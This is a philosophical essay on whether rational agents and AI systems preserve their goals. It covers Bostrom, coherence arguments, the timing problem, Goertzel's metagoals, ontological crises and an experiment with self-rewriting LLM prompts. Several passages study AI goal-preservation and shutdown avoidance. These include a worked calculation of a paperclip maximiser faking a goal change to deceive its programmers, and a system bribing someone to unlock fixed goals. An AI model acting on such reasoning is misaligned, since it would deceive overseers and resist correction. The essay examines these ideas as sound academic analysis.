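Suppose the chemist cares only about chemistry and will publish ten more papers if she stays in it. She learns that cello lessons would win her over to music, after which she would publish one more paper and give nine recitals. She would value the recitals by the time she gave them, but she doesn't value them now, so she compares ten papers with one and avoids the lessons. She would even give up two of the ten papers if that were the only way to avoid them.

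In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow used decision theory to study agents whose desires are picked at random. He found that instrumental rationality biases them towards preserving their desires, as Bostrom expected. But this bias can be outweighed, and its strength depends on how much the agent still has to do. If the chemist wants only to publish six reaction rates, she has a reason to keep that goal until they appear, but not afterwards. The argument therefore supports commitment in her case, and lasting goal stability only for goals that are never finished, such as making as many paperclips as possible.

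Bostrom thinks keeping the same goal may matter more than survival for software. A program that has made exact copies of itself loses little if someone deletes one, because the others will still pursue the same goal. But a program that survives with a different goal may stop pursuing the old one.

He also describes four situations in which an agent might change its final goals on purpose. It might make keeping its promises a final goal, and let others verify this, so that they will trust it in a deal. It might change a goal because someone else cares what its goals are. It might already want to become a different sort of agent, such as a compassionate one. And it might delete part of its goals to free up storage. For example, a household robot might delete detailed preferences about icebergs.

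In all four situations, the agent still judges the change by its present goal, so the reasoning in step 3 applies even though the conclusion that the agent will keep its goal does not.

People often seem happy to let their values change. Bostrom suggests this may be because we don't know exactly what our final goals are and want to leave room for finding out. But he also mentions someone who decides to have a child and expects to love it for its own sake, even though they don't much like children now. Such a person may want to become someone who cares in this way, or may want the experience of being a parent and accept the change of values that comes with it.

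### Conflict between earlier and later selves

According to a commenter on nostalgebraist's post, this argument applies even to an agent whose goals keep changing, though it has no single goal to protect. At any moment, such an agent would like its current goal to last. Its successive selves, which philosophers call time-slices, therefore agree that a stable goal would be best and disagree only about which goal it should be.

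The commenter imagines Alice, who turns into a werewolf at every full moon and then wants very different things. Once human Alice is strong enough, she will try to chain up the werewolf, cure herself or brainwash her other self. Or the two might agree to become a single agent with a compromise goal. Both might prefer this to Alice repeatedly turning a switch on and the werewolf turning it off.

Alice's situation is unusually favourable to the argument. She knows what the werewolf wants, and it comes back every month and undoes her work. The chemist changes only once, and the cellist she becomes has nothing against chemistry. An open-ended agent may also be unable to guard against a particular new goal because it can't yet conceive of that goal. It could still guard against change in general by refusing to learn or to rewrite its code, but it would lose whatever learning or rewriting would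 have done for its present goal.

Another commenter doubted that stable optimisers are more powerful. In their experience of designing systems, anything that optimises one exact measure without restraint tends to make choices that are terrible by almost every other measure. That is a good reason not to build such an agent, but it gives the agent itself less reason to change, because its choices still look good by the measure it optimises.

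The philosopher Derek Parfit described a milder conflict in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). A young Russian nobleman will inherit large estates in several years. He is a socialist and plans to give the land to the peasants, but he knows that his ideals may fade. He signs a document that will give the land away automatically and can be revoked only with his wife's consent. Then he makes her promise never to consent, even if he later asks her to.

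The nobleman protects the result he wants instead of trying to remain a socialist, so that the result won't depend on whether his goal changes. An agent that can lock in its results like this has less reason to keep its goal. His arrangement also shows that a working link from goal to action doesn't favour one time-slice of an agent over another. The older man might have as good a reason to fight the document as the younger man had to sign it, and the younger man wins only because he acts first.

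### Money pumps

The chemist paid £5 to exchange her concert ticket for reagent, then £5 to exchange it back. Philosophers call this a money pump. A longer example shows which changes of goal are expensive.

Suppose an agent has a ticket for an orchestral concert on the evening of day 30. A dealer charges £1 to swap it for a ticket to that evening's opera, and £1 to swap it back. On odd-numbered days the agent prefers the opera, and on even-numbered days it prefers the orchestra. If it swaps every day, it will pay £30 and end up with the ticket it started with. Another agent changes its mind once, on day 1, and prefers the opera from then on. It pays £1 and goes to the opera.

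The first agent can save its money by looking ahead. On day 29 it prefers the opera, but it can predict that on day 30 it will pay to change back. Swapping would cost £2 in total and achieve nothing, so it keeps the orchestra ticket. The same reasoning applies on every earlier odd-numbered day, so the agent never swaps and loses no money, even though its preference still reverses every morning.

Edward McClennen defended resolute choice, which means making a plan and sticking to it even if you later prefer something else. He thought, for example, that you should drink the toxin in Kavka's puzzle. A resolute agent could decide on day 1 to swap once and keep the opera ticket. The table compares the four agents.

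| Agent | Swaps | Total paid | Where it goes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reverses daily, doesn't look ahead | 30 | £30 | Orchestra |
| Reverses daily, looks ahead | 0 | £0 | Orchestra |
| Reverses daily, resolute | 1 | £1 | Opera |
| Changes once | 1 | £1 | Opera |

Resolute choice has a drawback that the table doesn't show. On day 30 the resolute agent goes to the opera even though it would rather hear the orchestra. It keeps its commitment by weakening the link from its goals to its actions, unless keeping to its plans has become one of its goals.

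An agent that looks ahead can also have a motive to bind its later selves, as the nobleman did. If on day 1 it values going to the opera £10 more than going to the concert, it would pay £1 for the swap and up to £9 more for a ticket that nobody can exchange.

The example also depends on the agent using the ticket only once. Someone who pays £1 every Saturday to exchange a bicycle for a car, and £1 every Monday to change back, gets to use both. A money pump also needs a dealer, and Bostrom points out that agents with incoherent beliefs don't lose much if they never meet a clever bookmaker or refuse to bet. The same is true of agents with changeable goals, although they can also waste effort without a dealer, as Alice and the werewolf do with their switch.

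### What coherence arguments imply

Money pumps appear in coherence arguments, which are meant to show that any agent that doesn't maximise expected utility could switch to a strategy that never does worse and is sometimes certain to do better. Some people conclude from these arguments that any sufficiently intelligent agent will pursue a goal and protect it from change.

Shah rejects this inference in *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior*. Take any policy at all, and let *h* be everything that has happened so far and *a* be an action. Define

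*U*(*h*, *a*) = 1 if the policy would choose *a* after *h*, and 0 otherwise.

The policy gets the highest possible utility at every step, so it maximises this function perfectly. This is true even of a robot that only twitches, and there is no particular way to exploit the robot. We therefore can't infer whether an agent has a goal in the ordinary sense from the fact that it maximises some utility function. Shah adds that Omohundro starts by defining an AI as a system that has goals, rather than deriving goals from coherence, and then argues that such a system will turn its goals into a utility function and protect it.

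Shah's construction also works for the agent that swaps tickets, since some utility function assigns maximum utility to swapping every day. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, describes a similar agent, which values a red ball at fifteen blue balls on Tuesdays and at ten on other days. This agent is coherent, so it has no obvious reason to change.

An agent whose goal seems to change may therefore have a fixed goal that mentions dates. One way to tell is to see what the agent does on Monday about Tuesday's trades. If its goal is fixed, it will willingly arrange to trade fifteen blue balls for a red one on Tuesday. If its goal is going to change, it will try to prevent that trade, which is a bad one by its Monday goal.

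Grace accepts that any behaviour could be coherent but thinks coherence still makes some behaviour more likely. Her example is an assistant program that buys its owner a gym membership for $5 a week. It upgrades to a $7 membership that adds morning classes, then takes a $1 discount for using the gym only in the evenings. It now pays $6 for less than it had for $5. Nothing is wrong if it wanted exactly this series of purchases, but if it wants its owner to have money and a good membership, its own preferences give it a reason to change.

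She compares this to two couples sitting in parked cars. One couple is happy there. The other can't agree whether to climb a mountain or swim in the sea, but will probably drive off eventually.

Grace expects agents that resolve conflicts among their preferences to keep much the same preferences and waste less effort, which would make them more forceful. But she doesn't conclude that advanced AI must be goal-directed, because nobody knows how strong the pressure toward coherence is, and it hasn't made humans coherent in hundreds of thousands of years.

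Shah is right about what the theorems prove, and Grace is right that an agent can have an incentive to resolve its conflicts. But that incentive comes mainly from preferences that undermine one another. It is strong for an agent that swaps tickets every day and weak for one that changes its mind once, so it isn't a reason to keep one goal forever rather than change goals occasionally.

### The timing problem

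A more direct objection is that an agent that drops its goal does nothing irrational. Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, distinguish means-rationality, which is choosing suitable means to one's ends, from ends-rationality, which is choosing one's ends for good reasons. Bostrom's argument is meant to apply to agents with almost any final goal, so it can rely only on means-rationality. Means-rationality requires an agent to serve the goals it has, so an agent doesn't violate it by failing to serve a goal it has dropped.

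In one of their examples, Ronya has the goal of eating cake whenever someone offers it to her. She abandons this goal on Monday night, and on Tuesday she declines a friend's offer of cake. Declining is not a failure by her own standards, because she no longer has the goal. She didn't fail on Monday either, because nobody had offered her any cake.

A common view of instrumental rationality lends this some support. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Instrumental Rationality*, someone who has an end but doesn't intend the necessary means can meet the "wide-scope" requirement by intending the means, dropping the end or ceasing to believe that the means is necessary. Critics reply that these are not equally rational, but they object mainly to giving up the belief, and dropping the end seems more acceptable.

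The paper's critics think the irrationality comes earlier. Marian wants to paint a wall blue, which will take two days. Unless she presses a button on the first day, she will lose this goal overnight and never finish. In a forum discussion of *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, one critic argued that she is irrational when she decides not to press the button, because she still wants a blue wall and knows she won't get one without pressing it.

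Southan and colleagues anticipated this objection. They accept that an agent normally shouldn't deprive itself of means it will need later, but make an exception when the means is the goal itself. If Marian loses the goal, she will no longer have it when she fails to achieve it. The critic answers that means-rationality is about taking the necessary steps, whether or not the agent later counts as having failed.

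The critic seems right about Marian. When she leaves the button alone, she has a goal, knows what it requires and doesn't intend to do it, which the wide-scope requirement forbids. She would have avoided this conflict if she had given up the goal before deciding about the button. The timing problem therefore applies better to an agent that drops its goal than to one that keeps the goal while knowingly letting it lapse.

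Southan also said in the discussion that the argument isn't a prediction of what agents will do. He agreed that keeping a goal usually makes an agent more likely to achieve it and is usually instrumentally rational. He denied only that abandoning the goal is irrational. An agent might therefore resist every change to its goals even if the timing argument is sound.

Whether a coherent agent would resist changes to its goals depends on how it evaluates the future. Suppose an AI can make 10 paperclips a day for two days. After the first day, it can switch to the goal of baking cakes, in which case it would bake 50 on the second day. The table shows how three agents would score these options, with one point for every paperclip or cake that counts towards the relevant goal.

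| What the agent adds up | Keep the goal | Switch to cakes | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today's results, by today's goal | 10 | 10 | Either |
| Both days' results, by today's goal | 20 | 10 | Keep |
| Each day's results, by that day's goal | 20 | 60 | Switch |

Several critics thought the timing argument applied only to the short-sighted agents in the top row. Southan denied that it depends on how an agent adds up results. One participant thought AIs would probably evaluate the future by their present goals, as people roughly do, and found the alternatives strange. For example, an agent that scores each day by that day's goal would want to give itself very easy goals. Southan found it plausible that AIs would evaluate the future by their present goals and therefore preserve them. But he pointed out that this is an assumption about what AIs will be like, whereas Bostrom's thesis was supposed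 to follow from instrumental rationality alone.

The definition of the goal-to-action link leaves the same choice open. An agent can act on its current goal at every moment and still be short-sighted. But a short-sighted agent has no reason of its own to buy reagents today for tomorrow's measurement. An agent that plans a long project for itself has to value the project's future results by its present goal, so it has a reason to protect that goal until the project is finished.

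### Learning that a goal is mistaken

An agent might also revise its goal because it has come to understand the world better. In *Fully Autonomous AI*, Totschnig (2020) argues against what he calls the finality argument. One version of that argument is that an agent could justify changing its final goal only by appealing to a higher goal, but by definition no goal is higher than the final one.

He starts with two objections that he considers inconclusive. The first is that people sometimes reorient their lives, as when someone leaves a political cause to devote herself to her family. Defenders of the finality argument reply that evolution left people with a muddle of drives and no real final goal. The second objection is that it seems unintelligent never to reconsider a goal. Defenders reply that this judges machines by human standards.

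Totschnig's own objection is that an agent's goal isn't separate from its understanding of the world. He borrows an example from the philosopher Steve Petersen. A superintelligence that wants to maximise the number of paperclips has to decide whether something shaped like a paperclip still counts as one once the superintelligence has left no paper to clip and no one to clip it. If it decides that such an object doesn't count, it won't turn the universe into paperclips.

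A technical definition would not remove the problem, because its terms also belong to a theory that might turn out to be wrong. Even the metre is defined in terms of light, vacuum and the second. An AI whose instructions mentioned phlogiston would have to decide whether to drop them as meaningless or work out what the people who wrote them would have wanted if they had known more. Totschnig concludes that an AI that reinterprets its goal in this way is in effect deciding for itself what its goal will be.

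Defenders can reply that the AI is still trying to serve the same goal. Bostrom mentions that an agent whose picture of the world changes might rewrite its old goal in terms of the new picture. An agent that wanted to preserve its goal would do this as carefully as it could, but there may be several reasonable translations and nothing in the old goal to decide between them. Totschnig's point about meaning therefore shows that an agent may be unable to keep its goal exactly as it was, but not that it wouldn't try.

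Totschnig also argues that a general AI would understand what goals are. It would know that a goal has force only if some value supports it, so it would adopt only goals that seemed valid by the values it recognised. Philosophers disagree about whether values come from the world, reason, evolution or the agent's own will, but Totschnig thinks that whichever view is right, we should expect the AI to change the goal people gave it.

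This argument is less convincing. An AI might understand what it means to justify a goal and still not care whether its own goal is justified, just as an anthropologist can understand a taboo without feeling bound by it. As Eli argued about Deutsch's view, criticism changes an agent's goals only if the agent cares about the standard being applied. If the AI does have a value that ranks above its goal, defenders can say that this value was its final goal all along. Totschnig would then have to show that the value could change too.

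His argument works better for an agent that has several values and already wants its goals to be justified. Many people are like this, and an AI trained on human writing might be too. So he gives good reason to think that a general AI may revise its final goal, but not to accept his stronger claim that we can be sure it won't pursue just any goal we give it.

### Changing a goal for an advantage

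Bostrom's first exception, in which an agent changes its goals to win trust, may matter more than his brief treatment suggests. Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020) begin *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Strong Orthogonality Thesis* with a story about a paperclip maximiser whose programmers are thinking of switching it off. It could promise to care about their welfare, but they would know it had no reason to keep the promise once it was safe. So it changes its utility function to give equal weight to paperclips and to what the programmers want.

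An example with invented numbers shows why this could make sense. Suppose the machine would make 1,000 paperclips if left alone, but there is a 90 per cent chance that the programmers will switch it off before it makes any, so it can expect to make 100. If it really changes its goal, they will leave it running and it will make 500. If it only pretends to change, it will make 1,000 unless they catch it and switch it off before it makes any. The chance of that is 60 per cent, so it can expect to make 400 by pretending. The real change is therefore best by the machine's original goal.

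Miller and colleagues argue that an agent can serve its old goal better by adopting a new one, because others may react to the goal itself. Their example is a villain with a brain scanner who threatens to destroy everything you value unless you change what you value. Keeping your old goal and behaving as if you had the new one would not satisfy him, because he can scan your brain.

Miller and colleagues think that an AGI will usually want to change its utility function only if it expects the change to lead to better results by its old utility function, it cares how other agents treat it, and those agents can at least partly observe its utility function. An AGI much more powerful than everyone else would have little reason to change. An AGI with many equals might have to give up nearly all of its original goal to compete. They suggest that such AGIs could end up with almost identical goals.

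Some of the advantages of changing goals are strange. If two agents have to agree how to split $100 or get nothing, one that would hate to accept less than $80 will probably get $80, but two agents like that would get nothing. A paperclip maximiser that expects to meet enemies could make itself hate green paperclips, so that its enemies will try to hurt it by making some.

An agent can sometimes get the same benefits without changing its goal. If it deals with the same partners repeatedly, a reputation for honesty may be enough. Miller and colleagues reply that cheating once may bring a large gain, and that a reputation means less for an agent that can repair it later by rewriting its goals. Others will also suspect an agent that changes its goal of faking the change, or of hiding a program that will restore the old goal. An agent whose goals are spread throughout a neural network might find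 it hard to prove otherwise.

A series of changes that each seem sensible to an agent can also defeat its original goal. Miller and colleagues imagine a paperclip maximiser that allies itself with a thumbtack maximiser, and both agree to value the two products equally. They then meet a powerful AGI that loves thumbtacks, hates paperclips and threatens war unless they adopt its goal. The two allies calculate that peace would produce enough extra thumbtacks to make up for having no paperclips, so they agree. The original paperclip maximiser approved each change according to the goal it had at the time, and it now wants to rid the universe of paperclips.

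The paperclip maximiser could have protected itself at the first step by adding a rule against any later change that would be worse for its original goal. But the thumbtack maximiser would then have had less reason to trust it, because the rule could still have blocked changes solely because of their effect on paperclips.

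## What can stay the same while goals change

The paperclip maximiser that came to hate paperclips approved every change it made to its goals, but no rule limited how far they could move in total. *Metagoals Endowing Self-Modifying AGI Systems with Goal Stability or Moderated Goal Evolution* (Goertzel, 2024) proposes rules for orderly change. Goertzel calls them metagoals because they are goals about the agent's own goals, and he wants them to leave room for self-transcendence.

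Other designers lock some goals in place. *Self-Aware Recursively Self-Improving Agents for Personal Singularity* (2026) describes agents with five layers of goals, from an unchangeable safety constitution at the top to the current task at the bottom. A lower layer can narrow a higher one but can't override it. An agent may adopt a new subgoal on its own only under strict conditions, such as being able to reverse the change and needing no new permissions. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a self-improving program that can read its utility function but not rewrite it.

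Goertzel doubts that such locks would hold in a human-level AGI. He thinks the changeable parts would find ways around the fixed ones, and that the system might persuade or bribe someone to unlock them. This is a fair worry unless the system cares about the locked goal, in which case it has no reason to get around the lock. Designers could therefore both lock the goal and try to make the system care about it.

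### Goertzel's metagoals

Goertzel describes two kinds of metagoal. Under goal stability, the system makes each change to its goals smaller than the last:

*d*(*Gₜ₊₁*, *Gₜ*) ≤ *c* × *d*(*Gₜ*, *Gₜ₋₁*), with *c* less than 1.

*Gₜ* stands for the system's goals after revision *t*, and *d* measures how different two sets of goals are. If the last revision moved the goals 2 units and *c* is 0.8, the next one can move them at most 1.6 units. The system puts most of its effort into its ordinary goals and some into this metagoal.

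Under moderated goal evolution, a system's goals may keep changing forever, but only at a modest pace. In one version, the system estimates the most its goals could plausibly have changed over a period and steadily moves that estimate toward a target. In another, it never lets its goals move more than a distance *k* in one revision.

The metagoal and the measure *d* may or may not be open to change themselves. For goal stability, this gives three versions.

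| Version | What the system can rewrite | What it has to slow down |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed metagoal, fixed measure | Its goals | Changes to its goals |
| Changing metagoal, fixed measure | Its goals and the metagoal | Changes to both |
| Changing metagoal, changing measure | All three | Changes to all three, by the current measure |

Goertzel allows the measure to change because a smarter system will probably find better ways to compare goals. But a new measure can also hide a change in goals. Suppose the chemist decides that how hard she works matters much more than what she works on. By that measure, giving up chemistry for the cello hardly counts as a change. To guard against this, Goertzel requires that the measure also change more and more slowly, as judged by the system's existing measure.

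### Two calculations

Goertzel bases the goal-stability metagoals on the contraction mapping theorem. Let *F* be a rule that turns any point in a space into another point of the same space. The space must be complete, which roughly means that it has no gaps. Suppose there is a number *c* less than 1 such that, for every pair of points *x* and *y*,

*d*(*F*(*x*), *F*(*y*)) ≤ *c* × *d*(*x*, *y*).

Then *F* leaves exactly one point *x*\* unchanged, and applying *F* repeatedly from any starting point leads towards it. After *n* steps, the distance to this fixed point is at most *cⁿ* times the original distance.

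If *c* is 0.8 and a system's goals start 10 units from the fixed point, they are at most 8 units away after one revision and 6.4 after two. After ten revisions they are at most about 1.07 units away (10 × 0.8¹⁰), and after twenty, about 0.12.

These goals settle 10 units from where they began. Under the theorem, every starting point leads to the same fixed point, so a system that began with compassion and one that began with a love of paperclips would end up with the same goals. A designer who wants compassion to last therefore has reason to want a system to which the theorem doesn't apply.

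Goertzel's metagoal doesn't satisfy the theorem's condition. The metagoal compares successive changes in one system, whereas the theorem requires different systems to move closer together. For example, two systems could have goals on a line, one starting at 0 and the other at 50. If both goals move right by 2 units, then 1.6, then 1.28 and so on, both systems obey the metagoal, but their goals stay 50 units apart and settle at 10 and 60.

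Perfect obedience would still limit how far the goals can change in total. If the first change is 2 units and *c* is 0.8, the total is at most 2/(1 − 0.8) = 10 units. If *c* is 0.99, the limit is 200. The limit therefore keeps the goals close to the originals only if the first change is small and later ones shrink quickly.

Goertzel doesn't expect the system to follow the metagoal perfectly, because he thinks chance events will keep disturbing its goals. He expects the changes to become slight but not disappear. He compares the metagoal to a force that damps an oscillation and says it would prevent unlimited drift. But the metagoal only makes each change smaller and doesn't pull the goals back to where they were. Once the changes stop shrinking, it limits only how fast the goals change.

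Goals can move far even if each revision is limited to a small change. If every revision moves them 0.1 units in the same direction, they will be 100 units away after 1,000 revisions. They typically end up about 3 units away if each revision moves them left or right at random. The danger is greatest when something pushes steadily in one direction, as when an assistant becomes slightly more flattering at every revision because its users like flattery.

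*MMLA* (2026) proves a similar limit on how far a learning system's probabilities of choosing each action can shift. On a scale from 0 to 1, the total shift is at most the sum of the limits on each update. If each update can shift the probabilities by up to 0.01, the bound reaches 1 after 100 updates and no longer rules anything out.

### What the mathematics leaves open

Mathematicians proved the fixed-point theorems long ago. Goertzel suggests that an AGI with the right metagoal would meet their conditions, but he says he has only "roughly sketched" the proofs. He also lists ways the argument could fail. For instance, the system might devote too little effort to the metagoal, a rare shock might undo years of gradual settling, or changes outside the metagoal's reach might weaken it over time.

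For moderated goal evolution in systems with plentiful computing power, Goertzel uses Schauder's theorem. By this theorem, if a continuous rule (one under which small changes in a point lead to small changes in the result) maps a convex, compact set into itself, it leaves at least one point unchanged. A convex set includes everything between any two of its points, and a compact set is, roughly, bounded and includes its edges. Goertzel argues that hardware limits would keep a system within a compact set for long periods.

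But a fixed point can exist without anything moving towards it. When a record turns, its centre stays still, and a scratch near the edge circles it without getting any closer. Goertzel relies on the system to search intelligently for changes that bring it nearer to a fixed point, so reaching one depends mostly on the search.

Goertzel's fixed points are probability distributions over the system's states rather than particular goals. If someone tosses a coin each morning to choose between chemistry and music, her distribution stays the same even though her goal keeps changing. Goertzel accepts such changing goals in moderated evolution, where he wants only the pattern of change to settle.

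He is more confident about very capable systems. In the 2026 debate with Shapira, he said he had convinced himself mathematically that a system above some threshold of intelligence can keep its goals stable, because it could simulate the effects of a change before making it. He had not found a way to prove this for a system barely at human level. One of his experimental agents occasionally rewrote its code and disabled itself, so it now tests changes on a clone first.

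Goertzel also suggests combining metagoals, so that a system could allow moderate change when conditions are good and fall back on stability when they are uncertain. But the system could set both metagoals aside if it couldn't survive or grow under either, which would remove the protection when it was under the most pressure.

### Language models that rewrite their instructions

A recent experiment illustrates how much findings about change depend on how it is measured. In *When LLMs Modify Themselves*, Stroganov (2026) let six language models from 2024 and 2025 write and revise their own system prompts, the standing instructions that shape a model's answers. Each model began with an empty prompt and could test a new version, adopt it or declare that it had finished. Across 54 runs, Stroganov told the models to make themselves better, make themselves happier, or do whatever they liked.

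Two Claude models decided to stop in all 18 of their runs, while GPT-4o stopped in only one of nine. Stroganov let one GPT-4o run continue for 101 versions. The prompt's vocabulary changed fast, with about 30 per cent of the distinct words new in a typical revision, but the quality of the answers showed no detectable change. When GPT-4o blindly compared answers written under successive versions, it couldn't reliably pick the better one in any of 20 comparisons.

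When told to make itself happier, Gemini-3 Pro called itself a weaver. It then rejected this because a tapestry is dead and doesn't grow, and called itself a gardener, but later it went back to calling itself a weaver. A rule that measured only the size of each step would have recorded a series of large changes, but not the return to an earlier description.

Honesty, clarity and curiosity appeared as values in most runs of every model, usually from the first version. This fits the idea that a few abstract aims can last while more specific ones change. But Stroganov measured the content of the prompts, and a model may write "honesty" in its prompt without becoming more honest. Every run also began with an empty prompt, so the experiment can't show whether models that started with different goals would end up with similar ones.

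### What governs changes to a metagoal

If the metagoal never changes, the system has one fixed final goal. That doesn't make it a fixed-goal agent in nostalgebraist's sense, because its other goals needn't be means to the metagoal. For example, the cellist may be determined never to change her life in a hurry, but she doesn't play the cello to serve that goal.

If the metagoal can change, something has to govern that change. Goertzel makes the metagoal govern its own changes, which avoids an endless series of metagoals, each governing the one before it. A club does the same when its rules let members amend any rule by a two-thirds vote, including the two-thirds rule itself. The club needs no higher rule, because any change to the two-thirds rule must pass under the current version.

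This arrangement makes sense, but it gives less protection than a fixed rule. A two-thirds vote of the club could allow amendments by a simple majority, and a smaller group could then rewrite everything else. A metagoal can weaken in the same way. Goertzel's formulas for the changeable versions still contain the factor *c*, so either *c* is fixed or it can drift too. If it starts at 80 per cent and rises by one percentage point at each revision, it reaches 101 per cent after 21 revisions. From then on, each change to the goals can be larger than the one before.

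At every moment, then, a self-revising agent needs something that determines how it will revise itself, though this can change over time. The agent still needs a working link from its current metagoal to the revisions it makes. Several of the failures Goertzel lists are failures of that link, since a metagoal no longer controls what the system becomes if it gets too little effort or if later changes bypass it.

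### When the old goal no longer makes sense

A metagoal also requires the agent to compare its new goals with its old ones, which can become impossible when its model of the world changes. de Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, considers an agent that has to keep a region at a certain temperature. Its designers defined temperature by the movement of atoms, as in classical physics. The agent then adopts quantum physics, in which atoms are neither basic nor clearly defined, so its new model may not include them. Its utility function now gives no value to any state the agent can describe. De Blanc calls this an ontological crisis, where an ontology is an agent's model of what the world contains.

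Designers could avoid the crisis by defining the goal in terms of the agent's own inputs, such as a reward signal, because these stay the same when the model changes. De Blanc rejects this because designers care about the world itself, and the agent might learn to manipulate the signal. He proposes translating the old utilities into the new model:

*U*new(*s*) = Σ P(*o* | *s*) × *U*old(*o*)

Here *s* is a state in the new model, and the sum runs over the states *o* in the old one. P(*o* | *s*) is the degree to which *s* corresponds to *o*. De Blanc chooses these numbers so that, as far as possible, each model can replace the other when predicting what the agent's actions will do and what the agent will see.

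He tried this on an agent that wants to stand at the right-hand end of a corridor. The agent believes the corridor has four squares, then discovers there are five. It can see when it is at either end, but the squares in between look alike. In the best of ten computer searches, the ends of the new corridor matched the ends of the old one, and the new middle square was split almost equally between the two old inner squares. The right-hand end therefore got a utility of 1 and every other square got 0, as most people would expect.

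A slightly different goal causes more trouble. Suppose the agent had wanted to stand on the second square from the left. In the old corridor, that square was one step from the left end and two steps from the right end, but in the new corridor these descriptions pick out different squares. By De Blanc's numbers, the first would have a utility of 1 and the second about 0.5, so the agent would stand one step from the left end. That would be a mistake if it had chosen its old square because it was two steps from a door on the right.

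Some concepts are easier to carry over. In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) use the example of a gas at a steady temperature, divided into large chunks. We can work out the temperature from any one chunk, and once we know it, the details of one chunk give us no more information about the details of another. They proved that when a concept meets both conditions, any other model that makes the same predictions about the chunks and accounts for what they have in common contains enough information to work out that concept. They also proved that no weaker conditions guarantee this.

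De Blanc's agent could therefore have good reason to expect to find temperature again in its quantum model. But the theorem assumes that the two models predict the same observations. People often adopt a new theory because its predictions are different and more accurate, so the theorem doesn't help the chemist who wanted to isolate phlogiston.

*Conditionalism & Goal Interpretation* (2025) draws the stronger conclusion that no goal can keep its meaning as an agent learns, and that only limits on reinterpretation can be stable. Its example is a goal set in 1950 to cure cancer, which was later discovered to be hundreds of diseases. Yet someone who wanted to cure cancer in 1950 could still want to cure all of them. The discovery raises a new question only if she can't cure them all and has to decide which to work on first. The terms used to state limits on reinterpretation could also lose their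 meaning.

It seems reasonable to count a translated goal as the same goal if it agrees with the old one wherever the old one gave a clear answer, and if the agent would have accepted the new one if it had known the new facts from the start. The temperature goal can pass both tests. In the corridor case, both readings pass the first test, and the second can distinguish them only if the agent had a reason for wanting that square. If it had no reason, there may be no fact about which reading preserves its goal.

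A goal that serves a further purpose is easier to repair than an agent's only final goal, so a fixed goal may be least secure where the agent has the most to learn.

### Acting for values one doesn't yet hold

A good translation preserves what an agent already wanted, but people sometimes set out to want something better. In *Aspiration* (2018), the philosopher Agnes Callard calls this aspiring to a value. One of her examples is a student who takes a class to learn to appreciate classical music. The student can't yet hear most of what is good in it, so she isn't acting on a full understanding of its value. Callard contrasts her with an ambitious person, who pursues a kind of success he can already appreciate, such as wealth.

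According to Callard, the student acts on a "proleptic" reason, one that anticipates a value she hasn't fully grasped. She has a dim sense of what is good in the music, knows it is inadequate and expects to improve it. Until then, she may also need to draw on motives she already has, such as wanting to please her teacher.

It is true that the cello student has the goal of becoming a music lover, but this doesn't explain what she sees in becoming one. Suppose someone offers to teach her to sway and close her eyes so that audiences take her for a profound musician. This would help her if she wants admiration, but not if she aspires to understand the music, even though she can't yet say exactly what she would be missing.

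Decision theory can represent her choice by giving a utility to "whatever is good in music", but she can only guess at the number because she lacks the understanding to set it properly. The link from goal to action still works in the meantime. She practises because of what she hopes to hear, and if she had aspired to paint, she would be drawing instead.

An agent with metagoals judges a change by how far it departs from her old goals, whereas an aspirant hopes to meet a standard that she will understand only later. Aspiration makes better sense of large changes that people are glad to have made, but it makes mistakes harder to detect. Someone who joins a cult may look back on her former values as shallow, just as the music lover does. Her later approval is better evidence of growth if she was free to turn back along the way and can explain what her earlier self failed to see.
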